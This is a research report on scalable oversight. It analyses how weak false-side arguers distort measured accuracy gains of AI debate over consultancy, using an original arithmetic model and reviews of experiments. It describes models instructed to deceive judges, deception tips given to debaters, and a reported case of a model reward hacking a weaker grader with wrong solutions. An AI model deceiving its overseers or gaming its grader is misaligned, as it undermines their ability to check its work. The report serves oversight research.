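# How a weak false-side arguer distorts the comparison between debate and consultancy

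## Debate, consultancy and what is being compared

Debate and consultancy are two procedures for getting a true answer from an AI model that knows more than whoever is checking it. In debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, defends one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers compare the two by how often the judge is right, and judges usually do better in debate. The significance of this difference depends on how well a model argues when the experimenter assigns it the wrong answer, which models trained to be honest often do badly.

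The comparison belongs to the field of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give two examples: confirming the solution to a graduate physics problem takes expertise, and evaluating a literature review takes more time than most supervisors have. The supervisor can also be another AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a natural way to build a new model is to let the previous generation grade it. The judge is then usually weaker than the model it grades. When they trained a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker model's verdicts as reward, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward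 kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Human judges are open to the same failure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common final stage of training a language model, people score or rank the model's outputs. The developer fits a "reward model" that predicts those scores, then trains the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The raters are the only check on whether those outputs are true, so if they cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this worry.

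Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help a judge who may be unable to find the flaw in a model's argument. A second, equally capable model can find the flaw and explain it. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### How the two protocols run

Michael and colleagues ran the version closest to a real conversation, with human judges throughout. The judge first read the question and the two candidate answers and wrote down a probability for each. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns until the judge ended the debate. Each debater's turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quoted from a source text. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked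 for another round. A judge who stays at fifty-fifty and stops at once scores −1, and the best possible score is 0. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The interface withheld speeches until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write.

Consultancy has the same setup as debate, with a judge, a question and two answers, but only one expert. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge asks whatever seems useful and, as in debate, decides when to stop. The consultant gets 1,500 characters a turn, 500 of them for quotation, so that a round of consultancy can contain as much text as a round of debate.

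Most later experiments used language models as arguers and fixed the length in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), a debate lasts three rounds. The debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the judge reads the finished transcript. A consultancy also lasts three rounds, and the judge asks questions between them. Debaters get 150 words per argument and consultants 300, which caps either transcript at 900 words. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) borrowed most of this design in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* but limited everyone to 150 words a turn.

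Both word limits skew the comparison. Doubling the consultant's limit gives a consultant arguing for the wrong answer twice as much space as a debater doing the same. Giving consultants and debaters the same limit removes that difference, but the judge then reads half as much argument in a consultancy as in a debate.

### The reading test

To test debate and consultancy experimentally, the arguers must know something the judge doesn't, and the experimenter must know the right answer. The standard set-up, called information asymmetry, is a reading test with the text hidden from the judge.

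The questions come from the dataset described in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The researchers hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read whole texts of about 5,000 tokens (the word-fragments that language models process) and wrote ten four-option questions on each. To find questions that nobody can settle by searching for a keyword, the researchers then gave each question to five other people as a speed test. These people saw the question and the options, and had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. If most of them failed but readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer, the question went into a subset called HARD, which makes up about half of the 6,737 questions.

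Debate experimenters take HARD questions about science fiction stories and keep two of the four options, the right one and typically the wrong one that careful readers most often named as the best distractor. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. The answer key is imperfect, and Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy.

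One question in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues is why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character called Reba on having as many babies as they like. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes Grampa on the hundred million dollars that his relatives are waiting to inherit. Each then accuses the other of misreading the quotation. The judge, who has never seen the story, has to choose between the two answers based on this exchange.

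Software keeps debaters from passing off invented passages as real by comparing every quotation with the story. It marks exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge is told to trust only the verified ones. When Khan and colleagues ran both protocols without quotations, accuracy fell in each because an arguer with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and argument together. So verified quotations help the true side, while the prose around them helps the false side, and any measurement of a false-side arguer's skill on QuALITY reflects how well it argues under this quotation check.

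Other tests don't hide a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, logic, science and image questions, where the judge and arguers see the same material but differ in ability. The judge can therefore check some claims unaided, and an arguer for the false side has no private source to quote selectively.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with a single unreliable expert. In RLHF, misleading answers arise as a by-product, for instance when a model learns to tell users what they seem to want to hear, whereas in consultancy the experimenter instructs the expert to give them. Ordinary use of a model has the same structure. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of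 a consultancy judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still use the design in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to simulate an RLHF signal.

A real model would probably be right more than half the time, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, but they fix the consultant's rate at 50% to make consultancy comparable with debate. A debate always contains one right and one wrong answer, so its judge starts at even odds, and the judge of a consultancy should too. An even split also avoids rewarding judges who simply trust the consultant. A judge who always agreed would score 90% without supervising anything if the consultant were right nine times in ten, but only 50% with an even split.

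Two numbers describe what happens. Let h be the judge's accuracy when the consultant is honest, meaning that the consultant defends the right answer, and let d be the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. Both are accuracies of the judge, so a high d means that the judge saw through the consultant. Then:

consultancy accuracy = (h + d) / 2

debate gain = debate accuracy − (h + d) / 2

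Khan and colleagues run every consultancy question twice, with the consultant arguing for a different answer each time, and average the results. Michael and colleagues pick the consultant's side at random, which gives roughly the same average over many questions. With human judges, Khan and colleagues report 88% accuracy for debate and 78% for consultancy, a gain of 10 points for debate.

The mean can hide how often the consultant fools the judge when defending the wrong answer. Suppose h is 90% and d is 60% in one case, and h is 70% and d is 80% in another. Consultancy accuracy is 75% in both, so a debate accuracy of 85% would give both the same gain of 10 points. But the consultant fools the judge on 40% of the questions where it defends the wrong answer in the first case and only 20% in the second, which would make the second consultant a poor stand-in for a dangerous adviser.

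Something like the second case happened in an experiment by Michael and colleagues. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one, which is more often than they did when the consultant was honest.

That result complicates the common complaint that consultancy is too easy for debate to beat. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a likely weak baseline because of the 50% rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy "artificially weak", and they let the model defend its own answer instead (an open-role rather than an assigned-role protocol). Both complaints make sense if the consultant lies well, because d is then low, which lowers the mean and makes debate look good by comparison. If the consultant lies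 badly, d is high, and consultancy scores better than it would with a competent liar. Debate scores can be inflated in the same way, since a debater with the wrong answer may argue just as badly. The measured gain from debate is too large if bad lying inflates debate accuracy more than consultancy accuracy, and too small if it inflates consultancy accuracy more.

### What "equally capable" can mean

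The obvious remedy is to compare debate and consultancy using a false-side arguer that is equally capable in both. People who say they have done this can mean at least three things.

They usually mean that the same model argues in both protocols. This is easy to arrange, and nearly everyone does it. Carro and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and consultants. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, use GPT-4o for both. Arnesen and colleagues start from one Llama 3 model and train a separate version for each protocol.

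On a stricter reading, debaters and consultants must have the same optimisation budget, meaning that equal effort goes into making their arguments persuasive. The usual way to make arguments more persuasive without retraining a model is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N versions of an argument, a scoring model picks the most persuasive, and only that one goes into the transcript. Khan and colleagues use N = 16 for both debaters and consultants in their main comparison. Kenton and colleagues report best-of-4 for debaters and mention nothing similar for consultants. This mismatch probably does little harm, because limiting the debaters to a single draft made no substantial difference to judge accuracy.

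Their prompts also differ, apparently in the opposite direction. The consultant's opening instructions, unlike the debaters', include a reminder not to concede and a statement that winning matters more than "absolute honesty". A consultant with the wrong answer therefore gets an explicit push to lie that a debater in the same position does not get, at least at the start. It is hard to say how much this changes d, but the model was not doing quite the same task in the two roles.

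Arguers with the same budget can still produce arguments of unequal strength. Best-of-N can only choose among the drafts the model writes, so if all sixteen concede the point, the chosen one does too. Khan and colleagues found that their arguers often conceded when defending the wrong answer, and they revised their prompts to reduce this. Carro and colleagues worried that arguers tuned for truthfulness would drift towards a shared position, so they required every argument in both debate and consultancy to stay in line with a fixed general stance. These precautions are sensible, but they equalise the experimental setup, and the comparison depends on how strong the resulting arguments are.

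The realised persuasive force of the case for the false answer is how far the arguer's text moves a given judge towards the wrong choice. The comparison needs arguers to be equally capable in this sense, but experimenters seldom check that they are. Consultancy results already include a rough measure, since 1 − d is the share of judgments in which the false side won. Debate results include no equivalent, because the judge reads the false case together with a rebuttal. When the false side loses, accuracy alone does not show whether it argued weakly or faced a good opponent.

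The force of the false-side argument may also differ between protocols even when the model and the budget are the same. In consultancy, the judge may ask outright whether the story contains evidence for the other answer, and a model trained to avoid deception may admit that it does. In a fixed three-round debate, the judge never asks the debater this question. The debater is instead told to rebut an opponent's attack, and an honest model may be more willing to do that.

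A direct check would be to show the same judge only the false-side speeches from both protocols. Khan and colleagues come fairly close, because they measure persuasiveness separately for right and wrong answers in each protocol. But they rate debaters by their results against other debaters, and consultants by how often a judge sides with them when no one argues back, so the two scales have no common unit.

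## A simple model of how false-side weakness changes each accuracy

Experimenters seldom measure how strong the case for the wrong answer was, but simple arithmetic shows how a weak one would change their results. Every debate has a false-side arguer, who defends the wrong answer, but only half of consultancies do. If false-side arguers tend to give themselves away, the judge gets help on every debate question but only half the consultancy questions. That help raises accuracy only on questions the judge would otherwise get wrong, and consultancy may have more of those, so weak false-side arguers don't always make debate look better by comparison.

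The model below is original to this report. It is deliberately crude, and a couple of its assumptions are false.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a false-side arguer leaks with probability L. A leak is anything in its text that shows the judge its answer is wrong, such as a concession or a quotation that supports the other answer. Assume for now that the judge always catches a leak and then chooses correctly. When there is no leak, the judge is right with probability q in debate and c against a false-side consultant. With an honest consultant the judge is right with probability h, as before. Then:

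debate accuracy = L + (1 − L)q

consultancy accuracy = ½[h + L + (1 − L)c]

The judge's measured accuracy against false-side consultants, d in the previous section, equals L + (1 − L)c. If consultants never leaked, d would equal c.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other and collecting terms gives:

debate gain = ½(1 − h) + (1 − L)[½(1 − c) − (1 − q)]

The formula is easiest to read as a count of mistakes. The term ½(1 − h) is the share of consultancies in which the judge disbelieves an honest consultant, and leakage by liars doesn't change it. The square bracket compares how often a non-leaking liar fools the judge in consultancy, ½(1 − c), and in debate, 1 − q. Leakage multiplies the bracket by 1 − L because it removes a fraction L of these mistakes in both protocols. The protocol that had more of them therefore gains more accuracy.

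Leakage therefore shrinks the debate gain when 1 − q is less than ½(1 − c) and inflates it when 1 − q is greater. In other words, weak liars make debate look less useful than it is if debate is better than consultancy at stopping liars from winning, and more useful than it is if debate is worse at stopping them.

At L = 1 the bracket disappears and the gain is ½(1 − h), whatever q and c are. Khan and colleagues mention this extreme when they warn against giving the false-side debater its own prompt. They point out that a debater that gave up whenever it was on the wrong side would produce 100% judge accuracy, but the protocol would be useless to anyone who didn't already have the answers. In the simple model used here, such a debate would still beat consultancy as long as judges sometimes disbelieved honest consultants. A positive debate gain can therefore appear in an experiment where no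 model ever argued competently for a false answer.

### A case where the gain shrinks and a case where it grows

The strong-debate case has q = 0.84, c = 0.60 and h = 0.88. These are roughly Michael and colleagues' results with human arguers, with h inferred from their consultancy average. In the model, they count as leak-free. The weak-debate case uses invented values, q = 0.60, c = 0.50 and h = 0.80, to describe a task on which judges can barely follow the debate but do reasonably well with an honest consultant.

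| Case | Leak rate L | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong debate | 0 | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Strong debate | 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| Strong debate | 1 | 100% | 94% | 6 points |
| Weak debate | 0 | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Weak debate | 0.5 | 80% | 77.5% | 2.5 points |
| Weak debate | 1 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

With strong debate, liars who never leak fool the judge in 16% of debates and 20% of consultancies. Full leakage removes this 4-point difference, cutting debate's lead from 10 points to 6. The remaining 6 points come entirely from judges disbelieving honest consultants.

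With weak debate, liars win 40% of debates and a quarter of all consultancies, so leakage corrects more verdicts in debate than in consultancy. Debate's true gain over consultancy is negative, but the measured gain reaches zero when a third of false-side arguers leak and +10 points when all of them do. An experimenter whose models usually leak would therefore report a clear advantage for debate on this task, even though debate would be less accurate than consultancy with competent liars.

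Every accuracy in the table rises with L. Someone who tuned prompts to maximise judge accuracy would therefore have an incentive to weaken the false side, which is why Khan and colleagues recommend tuning both sides for persuasiveness instead.

### Leak rates that differ between protocols

So far the model has one leak rate, and there's no good reason to expect that in practice. Let x be the leak rate in debate and y the leak rate in consultancy. Then:

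measured gain = leak-free gain + x(1 − q) − ½y(1 − c)

In the strong-debate case with x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, debate accuracy is 87.2%, consultancy accuracy is 84%, and the measured gain is about 3 points instead of 10. If debaters never leaked and consultants leaked half the time, the gain would be zero. If the original rates were swapped, so that x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the measured gain would be 14 points. Modest differences in leakage can therefore change the measured gain by as much as the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

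One reason to expect more leaks in consultancy is that consultants write more. In the experiment with human arguers, consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and debates 2.7. Consultants wrote about 1,000 characters a round, while the two debaters wrote about 1,300 between them. A consultant therefore produced roughly 4,000 characters per session and a debater roughly 1,800. If every stretch of text had the same independent chance of containing a leak, a 20% leak rate for debaters would imply nearly 40% for consultants. This probably overstates the difference, because a model inclined to concede may well do so in its opening statement, and the extra length would then add little.

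Questions from the judge are another reason. Michael and colleagues describe a consultancy in which the judge got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant through careful questioning. But failure to get such evidence was the most common cause of error in their consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same with human judges and language-model consultants, where it contributed to 74% of the mistakes.

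Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for up to six rounds, with a language model asking the questions. Judge accuracy rose with each extra round and false-side consultants became less persuasive, which suggests leakage under questioning. But honest consultants became less persuasive too, and the researchers guess that judges defer less to a consultant after asking it more questions. Such general suspicion would raise d and lower h without the consultant giving anything away.

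*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) reports a result that points the other way. It compares consultancy with a one-way version in which the judge reads a single argument and can't reply, using 100 grade-school mathematics problems and a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Consultancy was worse at favouring honest arguers over dishonest ones, and the paper concludes that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. So questioning may raise y if the judge is skilled at it, but otherwise may just give the liar more chances to persuade.

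In debate, the opponent matters more than the judge's questions. An honest opponent can quote the decisive passage, and the false-side debater must then either deny it implausibly or concede. But a model that is reluctant to lie may still be willing to rebut an opponent, so having an opponent could raise or lower x. It seems more likely that consultants leak more often than debaters, partly because Khan and colleagues found it particularly hard to remove concessions in consultancy. When their models revised arguments in response to criticism, a minor edit to the consultancy prompts sometimes changed the share of questions affected by concessions by 2 or 3 percentage points.

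### Judges who miss leaks and judges who learn from them

The assumption that judges catch every leak is too strong. Among the errors that Khan and colleagues classified, the judge misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the debate errors and 11% of the consultancy errors. In another 14% of the consultancy errors, the judge sided with a false-side consultant that had offered no plausible evidence.

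Judge models can be worse at noticing signs that an arguer is defending the false answer. A false-side arguer who can't find a supporting passage may invent one. The quotation check then marks it as unverified, which should give the arguer away, but the mark has no effect on accuracy if the judge ignores it. Before Khan and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions, its accuracy was about the same whether they marked an arguer's quotations as verified or unverified.

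To account for leaks that the judge misses, we can multiply each leak rate by the share of leaks the judge catches, assuming that a missed leak has no effect on the judge's accuracy. This share may well differ between protocols, because an honest debater can point out a concession and consultancy has nobody to do that. Suppose that in the strong-debate case half of the false-side arguers leak in both protocols, and that the judge catches 90% of leaks in debate but only 50% in consultancy. The effective leak rates are then 0.45 and 0.25, and the measured gain rises from 10 points to about 12. With perfect detection it would have fallen to 8. So the opponent can reverse the direction of the distortion without changing how often anyone leaks. But opponents don't reliably point out leaks. Khan and colleagues attribute 26% of their debate errors partly to an honest debater who failed to answer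 the other side properly.

Weakness on the false side can make the judge less accurate without ever showing up as a leak. If the two debaters drift towards a shared position, as Carro and colleagues feared, the judge reads two compatible accounts under different labels and can do little better than guess. In the model, this lowers q instead of raising L.

More seriously, h shouldn't stay fixed when L changes, because if liars often leak, the absence of a leak is evidence of honesty. A judge who starts at even odds and sees no leak should put the probability that the consultant is honest at 1/(2 − L). That's 50% at L = 0, about 63% at L = 0.4, and 100% at L = 1.

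Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge learns nothing from the arguments unless an arguer leaks, and that L is 0.4. Debate accuracy is 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6, or 70%. A consultancy judge who flips a coin when there is no leak gets 60%, so debate appears to gain 10 points. But a consultancy judge who has noticed that only liars leak accepts every consultant who doesn't leak. This judge is always right about honest consultants and always wrong about liars who don't leak, which also gives 70%. Debate then has no advantage, even though the arguers are the same.

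Judges need feedback to learn the pattern, and experiments differ in how much they provide. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer after each session. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges no feedback after the initial training, so those judges had less chance to learn what false-side consultants are usually like.

Even with feedback, judges may not extend the extra trust. When GPT-4 was an honest consultant in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right only 74% of the time, compared with about 88% for honest human consultants. The researchers suggest that catching a lie settles the question, whereas judges may still have doubts when they find none. An honest model that argues badly will also look suspicious. Whatever the cause, a low h increases the term ½(1 − h), which makes debate look better for reasons unrelated to how well it copes with lies.

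### What split accuracy reveals

Suppose an experimenter reports only the average accuracies, 85% for debate and 75% for consultancy, and half of the false-side arguers leaked in each protocol. The previous section gave two ways of reaching a consultancy accuracy of 75%. If h is 90% and d is 60%, removing the leaks lowers debate to 70% and consultancy to 55%, so the true gain is 15 points. If h is 70% and d is 80%, removing them still lowers debate to 70% but lowers consultancy only to 65%, so the true gain is 5 points. With the same published averages and leak rate, the reported 10-point gain is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

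The main argument for reporting split accuracy, meaning h and d separately, is that when leak rates are equal, an experimenter can find the direction of the distortion without knowing them. Leakage then reduces debate errors and false-side consultancy errors by the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether the debate error rate is above or below ½(1 − d), and the experimenter can compare the measured figures directly. If the debate error rate is less than ½(1 − d), leakage has shrunk the gain, and if it is greater, leakage has inflated the gain. Consultancy accuracy alone isn't enough to determine the direction, because it gives only the sum of h and d.

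The test is unreliable when the leak rates differ. In the strong-debate case with leak rates of 0.2 in debate and 0.5 in consultancy, the measured debate error rate is 12.8% and d is 80%, so ½(1 − d) is 10%. The test indicates that leakage inflated the gain, but leakage actually cut it from 10 points to 3. To correct for this, researchers can read the transcripts and count the leaks that judges acted on. Dividing the debate error rate by 1 − x and the false-side consultancy error rate by 1 − y then recovers the leak-free figures, if the rest of the model is right. Finding the direction of the distortion therefore requires split accuracy, which is enough on its own only when the leak rates are similar.

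We can apply this model to the error analysis by Khan and colleagues. Their human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a false-side consultant. False-side errors therefore occurred in at least 16% of all consultancies, which is more than the total error rate of 12% for debates. If leak rates were equal, any leakage made debate's advantage look smaller than it was. A higher leak rate in consultancy would have the same effect. The conclusion would reverse only if debaters' leaks had helped judges much more often than consultants' leaks did, which is possible because opponents can point leaks out.

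Average accuracy can also hide large changes in how much judges trust the consultant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of earlier experiments that judges agree more with stronger consultants. More agreement raises h and lowers d, and the two changes partly cancel in the average. Khan and colleagues encountered this when choosing prompts, and they warn that a stronger consultant prompt can have the same average accuracy as a weaker one. A judge who accepts the consultant's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong scores exactly 50%, whether the judge accepts 95% of answers or 55%. Kenton and colleagues found that when the consultant chose which answer to defend, their judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices.

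Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They instead measure how much better an arguer does by telling the truth than by lying. Their "agent score difference" is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer when an arguer defends it, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer when an arguer defends that. This measure tracks judge accuracy in a debate where identical models write simultaneously, but not in consultancy, and they conclude that earlier comparisons between the two protocols were incorrect.

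With the accuracies in the example above read as probabilities, the consultancy with h at 90% and d at 60% scores ln(0.90/0.40), or about 0.81. The one with h at 70% and d at 80% scores ln(0.70/0.20), or about 1.25. Debate at 85% scores 1.73, so its lead over the first consultancy, whose liars were more successful, is nearly twice its lead over the second.

This measure improves on the mean, but only because it uses a logarithm. Subtracting plain success rates instead would give h + d − 1, which is just the mean in another form. Leakage also affects the new measure, because a consultant that lies badly raises d and makes honesty look better rewarded than it would be with a capable liar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". Publishing both h and d lets a reader calculate either summary and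 see how well the liars did.

Separating the two kinds of error is also useful in practice, even if nobody leaks. Elasky and colleagues, who use judges to label a model's answers as correct or incorrect, avoid plain accuracy because it rewards a judge for defaulting to one verdict. When the verdict serves as a training reward, accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the model had earned. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and left the rate of rejecting right answers roughly unchanged.

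## What transcripts show about arguers assigned the wrong answer

The leak rates in the previous section were made up for illustration. Estimating real ones requires reading what false-side arguers write. Khan and colleagues read many transcripts while tuning their arguers and found that those assigned the wrong answer tended to concede, which they call a "self-defeating bias". Both debaters and consultants did this, even when the prompt told them not to. Arguers defending the right answer conceded much less, so a judge who saw a concession could usually tell which answer was right.

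### Why the false side argues badly

The transcripts show three ways a model can argue badly for a wrong answer. It may be unable to build a case, it may be unwilling to, or it may build a decent case and then reveal that it is arguing for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, and their impression was that the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. This ignorance hurts the honest side too, since a debater who doesn't understand the chemistry can't defend the right answer. The false-side debater may also not realise that its answer is false, in which case it has no reason to be reluctant to argue for it.

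The clearest case of reluctance comes from a procedure in which a second model criticised each argument and the arguer then rewrote it. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused to rewrite on ethical grounds, presumably more often when it was defending the wrong answer. The researchers then used the original argument, which had missed a round of improvement, and the judge never saw the refusal. Reluctance can therefore weaken the false side's argument without the judge seeing any sign of reluctance.

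In the same procedure, false-side debaters were more likely than honest ones to mention the critique in their rewritten arguments. A judge who saw a phrase such as "The critique suggests" often enough could learn to distrust whoever used it, even though the phrase concedes nothing. The researchers told the models not to use the phrase and rejected responses containing the word "critique". They also tried giving the false-side debater tips on deception, but judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

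Many concessions have more than one cause. On datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Khan and colleagues found it very hard to get a persuasive proof of a wrong answer. The debater would often concede, or write a flawed proof that reached the assigned answer and point out the subtle error it had introduced. A count of concessions would measure how often this happened, but not how much was due to the difficulty of the task and how much to honesty.

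### Reducing concessions

The most effective remedy seems to be choosing a wrong answer that is easy to defend. In a long QuALITY story, a debater can usually find quotations that appear to support the best distractor. Khan and colleagues say self-defeating arguments are rarer on QuALITY than on other datasets largely because its questions have such distractors. A good distractor helps a model that is unable to argue for a wrong answer, because it has material to work with, and a model that is reluctant to, because the answer is less obviously false.

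Kenton and colleagues generally paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. They also included MMLU, where Khan and colleagues had failed to stop arguers from conceding. Both choices should make the false side weaker than it was on QuALITY with the best distractor. However, when Kenton and colleagues read sample transcripts, they found the arguments cogent and well structured.

The other main remedy was to change the prompts. Khan and colleagues inserted a message, written as if by the model, confirming which answer it had been assigned, which noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. Consultants had to restate their side in a private scratchpad and remind themselves not to concede. For the rewriting step, the researchers repeated the assigned answer, forbade concessions and let the arguer ignore any criticism that would undermine its case. They also told the critic to be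 constructive, and to help build an argument without quotations if the story offered none. Some changes that worked on Claude didn't work on GPT-4, so the researchers eventually tested prompts on both at once.

These instructions gave the arguer no new information about the story, so where they reduced concessions, the model must already have been able to keep arguing. This is fairly good evidence that a large part of the problem on QuALITY was the model conceding when it could have continued.

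The drafts from best-of-16 sampling offer weaker evidence. The scoring model's ratings varied much more among the false-side debater's sixteen drafts than among the honest debater's. One might expect uniformly poor drafts from a model that was simply unable to defend the answer, but the ratings are only relative, and Khan and colleagues interpret the spread as a variety of poor arguments that the sampling filters out. The scoring model also rated the false side as less convincing as the rounds went on, which suggests that the false-side debater had trouble answering an opponent, however willing it was.

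Outside QuALITY, prompting didn't solve the problem. Khan and colleagues blame RLHF, which rewards honesty. They expect better debating on these datasets from "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate, but it couldn't produce compelling debates or follow complicated prompts.

Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. Their arguers were all models trained with RLHF to be honest, among other things, and this "may hamper the dishonest consultant/debater". They suggest repeating the study with helpful-only models. They also note that debate is supposed to encourage honesty, so an experiment on models that are already honest starts with some of the desired result in place. Michael and colleagues likewise suspect that helpfulness and honesty training partly explains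 why GPT-4 was such a poor dishonest consultant.

Testing a helpful-only model, trained from the same base model but without honesty training, would help show whether weak arguments for wrong answers come from reluctance or inability. If the helpful-only model fooled judges much more often when defending wrong answers, reluctance would be the likely explanation. If it did no better, the original model probably couldn't build the case. The test would have to include both debate and consultancy, because honesty training may affect them differently.

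### What went wrong when judges erred

Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions with human arguers in which human judges chose the wrong answer, and labelled the causes. Khan and colleagues did the same for arguers based on GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each label. A session can have several labels, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy, human arguers | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo | Debate, human arguers | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo |
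|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge failed to get key evidence from a false-side consultant | 52 | 74 | – | – |
| Honest arguer used evidence poorly | 20 | 13 | 46 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 20 | 11 | 38 | 25 |
| Honest arguer didn't answer the other side properly | 0 | – | 21 | 26 |
| Judge was misled by intuition | 24 | 3 | 29 | 5 |

In the typical consultancy error, a lying consultant quotes selectively, and the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or none exists. In debate, the honest side is more often at fault. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to use a quotation from the story that would have settled the question. Honest debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds.

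Michael and colleagues conclude that greater skill should help debate and hurt consultancy, because honest debaters would stop missing evidence and consultants would get better at hiding it. They acknowledge that the false-side debater would improve too, which weakens the argument because the error counts don't show which debater would gain more.

The figures from the two groups aren't closely comparable. The session totals and accuracies in the experiment with human arguers imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each protocol, so one session changes a percentage by about 4 points. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts to classify. The rise from 52% to 74% also doesn't prove that GPT-4-Turbo hides evidence better than people do. In one of the two versions of consultancy that Khan and colleagues ran, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript, so some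 of the failures to extract evidence were failures by the model asking the questions. The fixed length of their sessions also limited the number of questions.

The label in the intuition row is far rarer for GPT-4-Turbo than for human arguers, though it should be easier to satisfy. For human arguers, it means that the false-side arguer played to a judge's mistaken hunch, while for GPT-4-Turbo it means only that the judge relied on a mistaken hunch or prior belief. People may be better at exploiting a judge's misconceptions. But the human debaters could also see the judge's comments and current probabilities after every round, so they had a better chance of finding out what those misconceptions were.

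Both analyses include only wrong verdicts, which seriously limits their use for estimating leakage. If a false-side debater concedes in the first round and the judge notices, the verdict is right and the session is left out. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments, and their analysis omits the 792 that were right. Some of those were right because the honest arguer was good and others because the false-side arguer was bad, but the error analysis doesn't show how many there were of each.

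The debate columns can look the same whether or not liars give themselves away. As a made-up example, suppose that competent liars would fool the judge in 40 of 200 debates, and that the honest debater used evidence poorly in 20 of those 40. Now suppose that a random half of the liars give themselves away and the judge always notices. The judge would then be fooled in about 20 debates, and the honest debater would have used evidence poorly in about 10 of them. In both cases, the table would show poor use of evidence in about 50% of the judge's errors.

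Consultancy percentages are a little more informative, because leaks by false-side consultants prevent errors in their own sessions but not in sessions with honest consultants. The GPT-4 consultants tested by Michael and colleagues are an extreme case, because judges erred twice as often with honest ones as with false-side ones. With equal numbers of each, only a third of the errors could have involved a false-side consultant. Michael and colleagues labelled errors only in the sessions with human arguers, so their 52% covers the people, who lied well, but not GPT-4, which lied badly.

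Reading the transcripts of sessions that ended in correct verdicts would help, but some weaknesses would still be hard to spot. Michael and colleagues point out that showing a false-side debater made a mistake requires inventing a better lie, then guessing whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have failed to refute it. Concessions are much easier to recognise, so counting them in every session would at least give a lower bound on each protocol's leak rate.

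### Arguing against a model's own beliefs

An arguer assigned the wrong answer doesn't always believe it is wrong. When Kenton and colleagues asked their arguer model the questions directly, it chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. On the remaining questions, the false-side arguer was defending the answer it would have given anyway, so honesty training would not have made it reluctant. To study reluctance directly, an experimenter needs to know what the model believes.

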